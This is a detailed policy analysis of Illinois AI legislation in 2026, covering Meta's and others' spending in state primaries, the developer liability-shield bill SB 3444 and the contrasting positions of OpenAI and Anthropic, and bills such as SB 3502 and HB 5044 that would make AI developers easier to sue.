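Illinois Democrats kept pushing for state AI regulation despite Trump's order. Representative Bob Morgan wrote that the state had "a constitutional right and a moral obligation" to regulate AI in health care, public safety and other areas, according to IPM News' *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*. In a May statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Bill Cunningham said Illinois "cannot afford to wait for Washington to act". When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president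 were unwilling to pass a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests", Dougherty reported.

Lawmakers of both parties kept regulating AI after the order, according to the headline of *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), so this may not simply reflect Democrats opposing a Republican president. The order may still have made Illinois lawmakers more careful. Representative Gong-Gershowitz, who led the House working group, told Moore that any AI law would face "intense scrutiny", including from the federal government, so it had to be possible to implement and enforce.

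### Meta's spending on state elections

Meta's committee, Making Our Tomorrow, is an independent expenditure committee, so it can spend unlimited amounts on an Illinois race but can't coordinate with the candidate. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, which republishes state election filings, dates the committee's founding to February 11, 2026. Meta gave it $750,000 the next day, and the committee has no other donor on record. Between February 18 and March 9 it paid $561,032 to a single firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions. News reports that put its spending at about $750,000 seem to have used the size of Meta's donation.

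The committee supported four Democrats for the Illinois House. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (Miller, 2026) gives the amounts for Paul Kendrick and Adam Braun as of March 13. Subtracting these from the total leaves about $159,000 for Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade together. Miller also lists what American Future, a committee funded by the sports betting company DraftKings, had spent on the same races, including on attacks against two opponents.

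| Candidate | Seat | Meta's committee | Sports betting committee | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kendrick | 12th District | $230,000 | None | Won |
| Adam Braun | 13th District | $172,000 | $468,000 | Lost |
| Aja Kearney | 34th District | About $159,000 with Andrade | $291,000 | Lost |
| Jaime Andrade | Northwest Side of Chicago, incumbent | About $159,000 with Kearney | $364,000 | Lost |

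Independent spending on state races, including the race for comptroller, had reached $5.5 million by then. Two years earlier, such spending in legislative primaries was just over $500,000. Meta accounted for about a tenth of the new total and DraftKings' committee for nearly half, so gambling contributed more to the increase than AI did.

### Gifts from employees

Transformer also added up donations from AI company employees and found that Anthropic employees had given $11,200 to Illinois campaigns. Daniel Ziegler, a senior manager, gave $5,500 of this to Didech. Steven Bills gave another $4,500, split among Didech, Gong-Gershowitz and Representative Laura Faver Dias. Didech and Gong-Gershowitz sponsored two of the main House bills on AI, so these small gifts were much more closely aimed at AI legislation than Meta's money. The donations don't show that the donors influenced the bills, because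 people often give to politicians who already agree with them.

Donors who listed Google on their filings gave more than $137,000. The largest gift was $50,000 from Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, to Rahm Emanuel's committee for the Chicago mayoral race. Schmidt left Google in 2020, though he still has a large holding in its parent company, and a mayor doesn't vote on state bills. The total is therefore a poor measure of Google's interest in state AI legislation. Employees also give as individuals, and they may disagree with their employer or with one another.

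### The federal primaries

Much more money went into races for Congress, whose members don't vote on Illinois bills. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent $1,430,036 supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1,138,421 supporting Melissa Bean, who won her primary, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor was Anthropic, planned to spend $1 million against Jackson but backed out after complaints from Illinois Democrats and the Congressional Black Caucus.

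### What the money can show about influence

The winners of the March primaries were competing for terms that start in January 2027, which rules out the simplest theory, that Meta bought votes on the AI bills of spring 2026. Only one of Meta's four candidates, Andrade, was already in the House, and none of the four had led an effort that was particularly friendly or hostile to AI companies.

Advocates told Transformer that the spending was really about votes on statewide measures backed by Pritzker, such as a two-year pause on tax incentives for data centers and several social media policies. (The article refers to votes in the Senate, but all four candidates were running for the House.) This is a plausible reading of Meta's interests. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026), Pritzker proposed a monthly fee on social media companies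 on February 18, based on how many Illinois users they collect data from, which could cover Facebook and Instagram. Meta's committee made its first payment the same day, but Meta had set up and funded the committee a week earlier, so it was not simply reacting to the announcement. The advocates were also inferring Meta's motive, and they were not on its side.

Meta describes its aims more generally. It says Making Our Tomorrow supports state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", which include AI rules that favor innovation and policies that make it possible to build infrastructure. Meta also says it makes no campaign contribution expecting anything in return. Both statements can be true, since a company doesn't need to ask anything of the candidates it helps to elect if they already agree with it.

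If Meta hoped to stop Pritzker's measures that spring, it mostly failed. In June he signed a tax package that included new taxes on social media platforms and digital advertising, despite opposition from tech companies (Bloomberg Government, *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media*, 2026). The legislature left a pause on data center incentives out of the budget bill, but Pritzker ordered the state to stop processing new agreements from July 1, according to PwC. Nothing connects the legislature's omission to Meta's four House races, and many other companies and unions have a stake in data centers.

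Money can also influence legislators who never receive any, if they worry that a company will fund an opponent next time. Miller wrote that incumbents already hate primary challenges and could come to fear them if a billionaire or special interest might back the challenger. He also noted that Meta had promised to stay positive and that none of the committees he tracked had attacked an incumbent. Any such fear would be very hard to detect, because there is no recorded vote when a legislator drops an idea.

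The results probably didn't frighten many people. Andrade lost his seat even though Meta, DraftKings' committee and a group led by the Chicago billionaire Michael Sacks all spent money to help him. The Chicagoland Journal reported that one of Braun's opponents attacked him for his support from Meta and DraftKings. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project argued that attacks like this would make candidates "think twice about accepting this support", although candidates can disown independent spending but can't refuse it. Transformer suggested that Illinois voters might care enough about AI to make the money less effective. Four races are too few to tell, particularly as a gambling company also supported all three losers, and voters may have disliked it just as much.

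## SB 3444, the bill to shield developers from liability

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, a six-page bill, on February 4, 2026. It would have stopped people from suing the developer of a frontier model over certain very large disasters if the developer had published two safety documents and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill, and Anthropic lobbied against it. By mid-May, OpenAI had disowned the bill's central provision.

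### Models, harms and conditions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the full text of SB 3444, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. Either is enough, although some press coverage mentioned only the cost. A developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. There is no revenue threshold, so a startup that trained one would qualify. A company that only builds a product on somebody else's model would not, and people could still sue it.

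To count as a critical harm under the bill, a disaster must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill it counts only if the resulting harm reaches one of those casualty or damage thresholds.

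These tests exclude many harms from the shield. Families could keep suing over suicides linked to chatbots. Victims could probably also sue if hackers used a model to shut down a power grid, because people would have directed the attack.

To qualify for the shield, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The official synopsis and most news reports left out the requirement to follow the protocol, which made the bill look even weaker than it was. But that requirement applies only before release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after deployment, yet a developer that stopped monitoring would keep its shield unless the lapse was reckless.

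The protocol is a "high-level summary" of seven subjects:

- how the developer tests for critical harms
- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model is dangerous
- its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- whether and how it uses outside evaluators
- its cybersecurity
- its monitoring after release
- how it decides that a new model needs fresh assessment

The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it uses none. The transparency report identifies the model and summarizes the test results and the developer's response to any risks. The developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from both documents.

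A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. That makes sense for a minor update, but the developer would make this judgment itself, and a court would probably examine it only after a disaster.

A developer with a similar protocol could also count as compliant by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, the basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Or it could sign an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models, provided for evaluations of dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The developer would then certify to the state attorney general that it had such an agreement. A false certification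 would violate SB 3444, but the bill names no penalty.

Developers could also qualify for the shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some companies might have qualified in Illinois without doing anything new.

The EU and federal routes are loosely drafted. A developer that takes either one counts as having complied with the whole subsection, which includes the rule on recklessness as well as the duty to publish the two documents. A literal reading might therefore protect even a reckless developer if it had signed a federal agreement. A court would probably reject that reading, because the idea of compliance fits a duty to publish but hardly fits a condition about a developer's state of mind.

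Finally, the entire Act, including the liability shield, would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. A federal law that only required safety reports could have put developers back under ordinary Illinois liability law, even though the companies wanted both federal rules and protection from lawsuits. In March, the White House had urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

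### How the shield would work in a lawsuit

Tort law lets people seek compensation from a person or company that harmed them. At the April hearings, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explained that many of the early suits over chatbots rely on common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. Schweikert reported that Ramakrishnan thinks such suits won't be enough as AI systems grow more powerful, but that they provide an essential basis for new laws.

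Three standards of liability matter here. A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take, even if it doesn't know it is being careless. It is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway without a good reason. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the harm even if it was careful. Strict liability usually applies to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products.

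Suppose an invented developer, Lakeside, publishes a protocol promising to test its frontier model for help with chemical weapons. It runs the tests, the model passes, and Lakeside publishes a summary. A week before release, its engineers adjust the model so that it refuses fewer harmless questions. The protocol doesn't mention retesting after late changes, and nobody at Lakeside thinks to do it, though a careful developer would have. The adjustment also stops the model from refusing to explain how to produce a nerve agent. A small group follows the model's instructions and kills 120 people in a train station.

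Under ordinary tort law, the families can sue Lakeside for negligence. They must persuade a court that the company owed a duty of care to strangers, that a reasonable developer would have retested, and that the attack would not have happened without the model. Lakeside will reply that the murderers caused the deaths, so the families must also show that such a crime was a foreseeable result of Lakeside's carelessness. They could easily lose. But if they win and damages average $5 million per death, Lakeside will owe them $600 million.

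The families could also argue that the model was a defective product, which wouldn't require them to prove carelessness. They would first have to convince the court that a model is a product. *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products* (Warnick, 2026) describes this as one of two threshold questions that defendants have used to limit or avoid liability in Illinois.

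Under SB 3444, the families would almost certainly lose. The attack is a critical harm because it killed more than 100 people with a chemical weapon and a frontier model materially enabled it. Lakeside published both documents and did what its protocol promised. It was careless, but it wasn't reckless because it didn't know of the danger. It therefore owes nothing, and the product defect claim also fails because the shield isn't limited to negligence. The families can still sue the attackers, but the attackers are unlikely to have $600 million.

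Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| Facts | Ordinary tort law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| The original example, with 120 deaths | Families may win | Lakeside has a shield |
| 90 deaths, no other serious injuries, under $1 billion in property damage | Families may win | No shield, so families may win |
| An engineer warned managers about the nerve agent and they released the model anyway | Families have a much stronger case | Lakeside was probably reckless and has no shield |
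| The protocol promised a retest and Lakeside skipped it | Families may win, with the broken promise as evidence | No shield, so families may win |
| The attackers used the model through another company's app | Families may sue both companies | Lakeside has a shield but the app company doesn't |

At $5 million per death, Lakeside might owe $450 million in the case with 90 deaths but nothing if 120 people died. No company would want more victims for that reason, but the bill would remove the threat of a lawsuit for the disasters that safety laws are mainly supposed to prevent.

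Lakeside loses its liability shield if it promises a retest and forgets to run it, but keeps the shield if it never promised one. A developer's lawyers would therefore have a good reason to keep the protocol vague.

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

Cunningham presented the bill at his subcommittee's hearing on April 9. On the same day, WIRED reported that OpenAI was backing it. Until then, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that would make developers liable, and several policy experts told WIRED that SB 3444 was more extreme than anything the company had supported. Isabel Miller (2026) quoted WIRED's report at length in *It's just a bill*, a post on the political site Capitol Fax.

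Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. In the remarks WIRED reported, she argued against a patchwork of state laws and said that state laws can work if they "reinforce a path toward harmonization with federal systems". Jamie Radice, a spokesperson, said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois have the technology. In the published quotations, neither gave a reason why victims of a disaster should be unable to sue.

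Cunningham soon backed away from the liability shield. On April 14, Politico published an email in which he wrote that the bill might change before a vote. According to PPC Land, he called it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers". He added that Illinois had long held corporations responsible for negligence and would treat the AI industry the same way. The bill as he filed it would have shielded developers from negligence liability for critical harms.

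A commenter on Capitol Fax suggested that Cunningham may have filed the bill as an opening offer, since sponsors sometimes start with the most favorable language they can imagine to leave room to negotiate. That would fit his email, but he could also have been reacting to five days of bad publicity.

OpenAI's statement to Politico also did not match the bill. The company said it wanted a consistent safety framework, with penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 contained no such penalties, so a developer that ignored the bill completely would have lost only the liability shield.

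Anthropic came out against the bill that same week in a statement to Fortune. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the shield's scope, since it covered only critical harms that developers did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic preferred SB 3261, a safety bill with child protection rules.

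Anthropic lobbied as well as making statements, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, which relayed another WIRED report. Cunningham was the obvious person to lobby, as both the bill's sponsor and the subcommittee chair.

Anthropic also trains frontier models, so it opposed a protection it could have used. This makes its objection more credible than if the bill had helped only a competitor. But the company has built much of its reputation on safety and stood to gain from a public contrast with OpenAI. Munis described the dispute as the latest round in a feud between the two companies, whose chief executives had been criticizing each other's approach to safety.

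### Arguments about the shield

One argument for the bill is that the law is unsettled. No federal statute determines who is responsible if an AI system contributes to a large disaster, as Tolomia noted, and Congress showed little sign of passing one. SB 3444 would have given developers a clear rule and a reason to publish their safety plans and follow them. But California already required large developers to publish theirs, and New York was about to. Illinois would have given up its residents' right to sue in exchange for documents that it could mostly have read anyway.

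A more serious argument is that lawsuits are a poor way to prevent catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, made a similar argument in a blog post about California's SB 53. Liability normally works partly through insurers, who estimate a client's risks, charge accordingly and insist on precautions. The post argues that insurers are unlikely to be able to model the most significant AI risks accurately, or to get developers to take meaningful steps to reduce them. A company also can't pay more than it has, so once the possible damages would bankrupt it, the prospect of an even worse disaster adds no deterrent.

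These are good reasons not to rely on liability alone, but weaker reasons to abolish it. The post is about whether to impose stricter liability, not whether to remove the ordinary duty of care. Even if lawsuits did not change how developers behave, they would still give victims a way to get compensation, and SB 3444 offered victims no substitute.

Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University and specializes in AI liability, criticized the standard of intent or recklessness. She told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. "They are setting the bar very low here," she said, adding that it would be very hard to prove someone had done something intentional involving AI.

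Her comparison assumes that building frontier models is one of those dangerous activities, which the courts may not accept. If they didn't, the normal standard would be negligence, and the bill would still hold developers to a much lower standard. Her point about proof is strongest for intent. Recklessness is somewhat easier to prove, since internal emails may show that a company knew of a danger. SB 3444 also didn't specify whether victims would have to prove recklessness or the developer would have to disprove it, which could decide the outcome of a case like this.

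Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". He said developers would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events by meeting "a very weak requirement". Weil already favored the opposite policy, having worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, but the text of SB 3444 largely supports his criticism. The required documents are summaries with no minimum standard, and in return the developer is protected from every claim over a critical harm unless its conduct was at least reckless.

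Other dangerous industries face stricter rules. PPC Land pointed out that companies are strictly liable for oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies also pay into insurance pools that cover claims once a plant's own insurance runs out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs.

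Weil did not think lawmakers could simply copy this arrangement for AI. He told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such consensus about AI. If the government covered the worst losses without regulating AI as closely as nuclear power, he said, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". SB 3444 would instead have left victims to bear the worst losses, and its only rules were the conditions developers had to meet to be shielded from liability.

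Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". He suggested to Politico that states could require AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to work out how large the risks are.

That idea depends on the liability that SB 3444 would have removed. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments on the draft advice to California's governor, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. Liability insurance pays claims against the policyholder, who has no reason to buy it if nobody can bring a claim. Bullock's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his own institute's blog post. If insurers can't model catastrophic AI risks, requiring insurance against them might lead to arbitrary prices or no policies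 at all. Bullock seems to hope that insurers would learn to model the risks once they had to, but nobody has tested that yet.

A February poll by Impact Research for the Secure AI Project and Encode suggested that voters disliked the idea of a shield. Scott Wisor cited its finding of 90 percent opposition when he told WIRED that the bill had a slim chance of passing. He said the poll asked people "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability". SB 3444 offered a narrower exemption, which applied only to some disasters and came with conditions. Some respondents might have found that more acceptable, but a politician would still have had to defend a shield for disasters with 100 or more victims.

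### OpenAI disowns the safe harbor

In the second week of May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She explained, in an excerpt published in Miller's May 15 edition of *It's just a bill*, that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill also contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and offered a path towards national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement".

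Some evidence supports this account. Niedermeyer's reported testimony in April was about harmonization, not lawsuits, and OpenAI had wanted harmonization for a while. The EU and federal routes in SB 3444 match the exemption that Lehane (2025) had requested in his August letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish a protocol or a transparency report. The bill mentions those documents only as conditions for the safe harbor, and the EU and federal routes are only other ways to meet those conditions. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have contained hardly anything for OpenAI to support. OpenAI must have known this if it read the bill before testifying, and Cutinello's description of the bill as an OpenAI initiative suggests that the company knew the text well.

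OpenAI also waited about a month to correct any misunderstanding of its position. It could have done so when WIRED reported on the liability shield on April 9, but its spokesperson responded to that report by supporting "approaches like this". By the time OpenAI made the correction, the bill had drawn widespread criticism and its own sponsor had predicted that the shield would not survive, so OpenAI had little to lose by giving it up.

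OpenAI probably cared most about harmonization and was happy to accept a liability shield with it until the shield became embarrassing. The better evidence of a real change is that OpenAI, like Anthropic, endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### The bill's fate and its authorship

The Senate never voted on SB 3444, in committee or on the floor. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next, on May 22, the day after senators passed SB 315. In July, BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, still listed this as the last action and Cunningham as the only sponsor. The bill could still move before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, but there is little reason to expect it, since its sponsor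 has doubts and its main backer opposes its central provision.

It is still unclear who wrote SB 3444. Cutinello called it "an initiative of OpenAI" but didn't report who drafted it. Gizmodo credited Cunningham as the author, which may only mean that he sponsored it. The bill has a reference number from the Legislative Reference Bureau, the state office that puts legislators' proposals into legal form, but so does nearly every Illinois bill. The number doesn't show whether the senator brought the bureau a rough idea or a finished draft from a company. The overlap with Lehane's letter makes it plausible that the EU and federal routes came from OpenAI, but the letter was about complying with safety rules, so it is weaker evidence for where the liability shield came from.

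## SB 3502 and HB 5044, the bills to make developers easier to sue

SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits, but other bills would have exposed them to more. Senator Rachel Ventura's SB 3502 would have let people sue over carelessly designed AI systems. HB 5044, from Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, would have made chatbot companies pay for injuries even if the companies had been careful. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, wanted to stop companies from disclaiming responsibility for what their chatbots tell people. None of these bills became law.

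### SB 3502

SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), covers generative AI and "high-impact" systems, such as those used in vehicles or in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system is a developer, regardless of company size. A business that only uses the system (a deployer) would face the same liability as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it in violation of the developer's stated terms. Deployers with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users are exempt.

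Both people and businesses could sue. The bill's definition of harm includes death, injury and property damage, but also financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional harm and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". Including financial loss matters because Illinois courts generally don't let people sue in tort when a defective product causes only financial loss.

SB 3502, which the legislature's website calls the "AI Product Liability Act", would hold developers to a standard of reasonable care rather than strict liability. To win a case about bad design, a victim would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. The victim would also have to show that a practical alternative would have reduced the risk without making the product much less useful. That alternative could be different training data, more testing or a more cautious release.

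To earn a presumption that its product was not defective, a company would have to test and audit the system in line with industry best practices, such as the risk management framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would also have to reduce foreseeable risks, disclose them and keep a data sheet for the attorney general. Products that children are likely to use would need further assessments and restrictions. A victim could still overcome the presumption with evidence of a defect.

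Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a nearly identical bill the same day, SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). In that bill, too, the presumption only helps the defendant. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), in a chapter by the defense law firm Johnson & Bell, wrongly describes SB 3590 as presuming a product defective if the company failed to test it.

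Other provisions favor victims. Illinois law normally gives nothing to plaintiffs who bear more than half the blame, but SB 3502 would only reduce their award. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it took effect, even if the harm happened earlier. Developers would surely have challenged that provision in court.

SB 3502 is poorly drafted in places. It lists careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty as things a plaintiff must establish, and joins them with "and". Read literally, the bill would require a plaintiff to prove all three, which would make claims very hard to win. Another clause requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer did account for foreseeable misuse, when the drafters must have meant that it didn't. A court might have applied the intended meaning despite these mistakes, and an amendment could have fixed them, but the subcommittee's list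 from early May shows no amendment to the bill.

### Ventura's aim and the threat of class actions

Ventura told Transformer that the fear of being sued might push companies into more research and "a little bit more trial and error" before they release products. Transformer described SB 3502 as deliberately broad, to slow AI development. The presumption for tested products fits this aim because it gives companies a legal reason to spend time on testing. But ordinary negligence law already gives them some reason to be careful. SB 3502 would mainly have added a longer list of harms and a clear statement that AI systems are products.

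Transformer also reported that the bill would expose developers to class actions. SB 3502 sets no damages or attorney's fees, and it doesn't mention class actions. Plaintiffs would have had to bring them under the state's ordinary procedure, which lets one or a few people sue on behalf of a large group if the group's claims mostly raise the same questions.

Suppose a flaw in a budgeting chatbot costs 200,000 people $150 each. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $150, so the developer would probably pay very little. A class action would combine those losses into a $30 million claim, enough to attract good lawyers and perhaps make the developer settle even if it expects to win.

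Class actions work less well for the harms that legislators discussed most. After a suicide, a court has to look at one person's conversations and circumstances, so families would usually sue separately. SB 3502 also lacks the fixed payments that have made the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act so expensive for companies. Under that law, people can claim $1,000 or more without proving financial loss. Some AI companies' terms of use also require customers to arbitrate disputes individually, and the bill doesn't address those terms.

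### HB 5044

HB 5044, the Illinois General Assembly's two-page *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), treats chatbots as products and makes a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, "regardless of whether the chatbot provider exercised all reasonable care". A provider is anyone who creates a chatbot, distributes it or makes it available, so a shop that put a licensed chatbot on its website would be liable too.

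Users could seek actual damages, a court order against the provider and reasonable attorney's fees. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Johnson & Bell pointed out in Chambers that shifting the fees to the company would make many more disputes worth pursuing.

HB 5044 doesn't make clear how strict the liability would be. In an ordinary strict liability case, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. The bill refers to such cases, but its main sentence on liability doesn't mention defects. A court could therefore require proof of a defect or hold a provider liable for a chatbot that wasn't defective. The bill doesn't define injury either, so lost money and emotional distress may or may not count.

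Only users can sue under HB 5044, which makes it narrower than SB 3502 in that respect. In the earlier example of Lakeside, the invented developer whose model helped attackers kill 120 people, HB 5044 would not have helped the victims' families, because the victims weren't using the model. SB 3502 would have covered the families, but they would have had to prove that Lakeside was careless.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says HB 5044 is based on the liability section of its model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill (EPIC, 2026). EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified for HB 5044 on May 4 and called it "an important step toward accountability for tech companies". EPIC has backed similar provisions in several other states, so it, like OpenAI, was trying to get the same language into many states' laws.

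The state attorney general's office also supported HB 5044. Ashley Hokenson, the deputy attorney general for policy, said the office had reviewed cases in which false information from chatbots had harmed people, The Center Square reported.

### Rezin's chatbot bill

Rezin's SB 3368, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), mostly concerns companies that offer chatbots to the public. It exempts developers that only license their technology to such companies, but covers developers that run their own chatbots. If a chatbot gave misleading or harmful information that caused a loss, the company could not disclaim liability, even if it had warned users that they were talking to a machine. It would owe nothing for a financial loss if it corrected the information and largely repaired the harm within 30 days of hearing about it.

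At the April hearings, senators complained that chatbot companies use their terms of service to escape responsibility, which SB 3368 would have made harder. "Large corporations shouldn't be allowed to hide behind a computer algorithm," Rezin said, according to Schweikert. However, banning disclaimers does not in itself create liability, so a user might still have needed another legal basis for a claim.

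The rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, are stricter. A company would have to use reasonable methods to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm and to find out whether a user is a minor. It would be strictly liable if it broke the rules on age checks and parental consent, and a minor then self-harmed as a result of using the chatbot.

| | SB 3502 | HB 5044 | SB 3368 |
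|---|---|---|---|
| Who could face a lawsuit | Developers, and deployers that change or misuse a system | Anyone who makes, distributes or offers a chatbot | Companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot |
| Who could sue | People and businesses | Users | Users, and perhaps others who suffer bodily harm |
| Basis of liability | Lack of reasonable care | Injury to a user, perhaps with proof of a defect | Harmful or misleading answers; strict liability for some self-harm by minors |
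| Protection for companies | Presumption in favor of tested products | None | 30 days to put a financial loss right |
| Attorney's fees | Not mentioned | Company pays if the user wins | Not mentioned |

### How the industry responded

By late March, Ventura still had no meaningful response from Apple, Google or TechNet, though her office told Transformer that it had been trying to arrange meetings with lobbyists. TechNet, which had promised to work with her, said it wanted to preserve "an environment that supports continued innovation" but did not give its view of SB 3502.

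At the Senate hearing on April 9, Meghan Pensyl testified for the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) told the subcommittee that product liability and strict liability are a poor fit for AI because they judge companies by outcomes rather than conduct. She argued that a developer may build a system that suits one purpose and a customer may then use it for something riskier. BSA preferred clear obligations for each type of company, but it was open to a duty of care, especially one with a list of steps that companies could take to meet it.

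SB 3502 comes fairly close to that description. It requires reasonable care, treats developers and deployers differently, and lists steps that earn a presumption of safety, including use of the NIST framework that BSA also recommended. The main difference is who enforces the law. Pensyl wanted only the attorney general to do so, which would have ruled out private lawsuits under both SB 3502 and HB 5044. In her testimony, she criticized Ventura's privacy bill by number but didn't mention SB 3502.

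NetChoice (2026) made the fullest case against HB 5044, in written testimony dated May 1. It argued that a defective brake pad fails in a predictable way, while a chatbot keeps changing and the same answer can help one user and harm another. Because nobody can predict every failure before release, it argued, strict liability would make companies pay for harms they could not have foreseen. It warned that some companies would avoid building useful products. BSA also sent the House a letter on the bill that day (BSA, 2026).

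NetChoice was right that HB 5044 is vague about what a user must prove. Its claim that the definition of a chatbot might include a Spotify playlist description or GPS directions is much weaker, because the definition requires the system to simulate conversation or interaction between people. NetChoice also went too far in writing that HB 5044 "is not liability in any traditional legal sense". Illinois courts have applied strict liability to products since the 1960s, although only when the product is defective.

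The unpredictability of chatbots can also be an argument for strict liability. When a failure nobody could foresee injures a user, the company can spread the cost over millions of customers, while the user can't. Strict liability also spares victims from reconstructing a company's internal testing to prove that it was careless. But a company might have to pay for every failure and get no credit in court for the many people its chatbot talked out of suicide. That could push companies to make their chatbots refuse all sensitive conversations, including the helpful ones.

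NetChoice also argued that existing fraud and negligence law was sufficient, and the Illinois Chamber of Commerce made a similar point about state laws in general. Ketan Ramakrishnan gave legislators a reason to doubt this at the April hearings, where he warned that common-law suits won't be enough as AI grows more powerful. He didn't endorse either bill in his reported remarks, which are compatible with safety regulation instead of broader liability.

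Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 3502, argued for new liability by saying that the "15-year experiment" of hoping technology companies would do the right thing had failed, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura’s historic AI protection package heard in committee*.

### Why the bills stopped

HB 5044 stalled before most of this argument took place. The House assigned it to the Judiciary – Civil Committee on March 4 and sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 27, the deadline for House bills to leave committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026). NetChoice and BSA sent their letters five weeks later, too late to have caused the bill to miss the deadline, though the letters may have made it harder to revive. Companies could have lobbied privately before the deadline, or the committee may not have gotten to the bill.

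SB 3502 lasted longer and gained support. PRIA's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, lists 13 co-sponsors, all Democrats. Three joined in the week after the April hearings, and seven more on April 28. Counting Ventura, 14 senators sponsored the bill, which needed 30 votes to pass the Senate. PRIA lists no vote on it.

The Senate extended the deadline for SB 3502 to May 15. Johnson & Bell took this as a sign that SB 3502 and SB 3590 were advancing, but many stalled bills got the same extension. One was Edly-Allen's bill on labeling AI-generated content, which went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3263* (2026) shows. Rezin's SB 3368 went back the same day, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and so did SB 3444. SB 3502 almost certainly went back then too.

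The calendar therefore explains how the bills stopped, but not why the committees never voted on them. If industry lobbying stopped SB 3502, it is odd that the liability shield seems to have ended the same way. Lobbyists may still have helped keep broad liability out of the package that Senate Democrats presented in May, but there is no public evidence that they did. Gong-Gershowitz led the House working group on AI, so she may also have decided that other bills had a better chance than her own.

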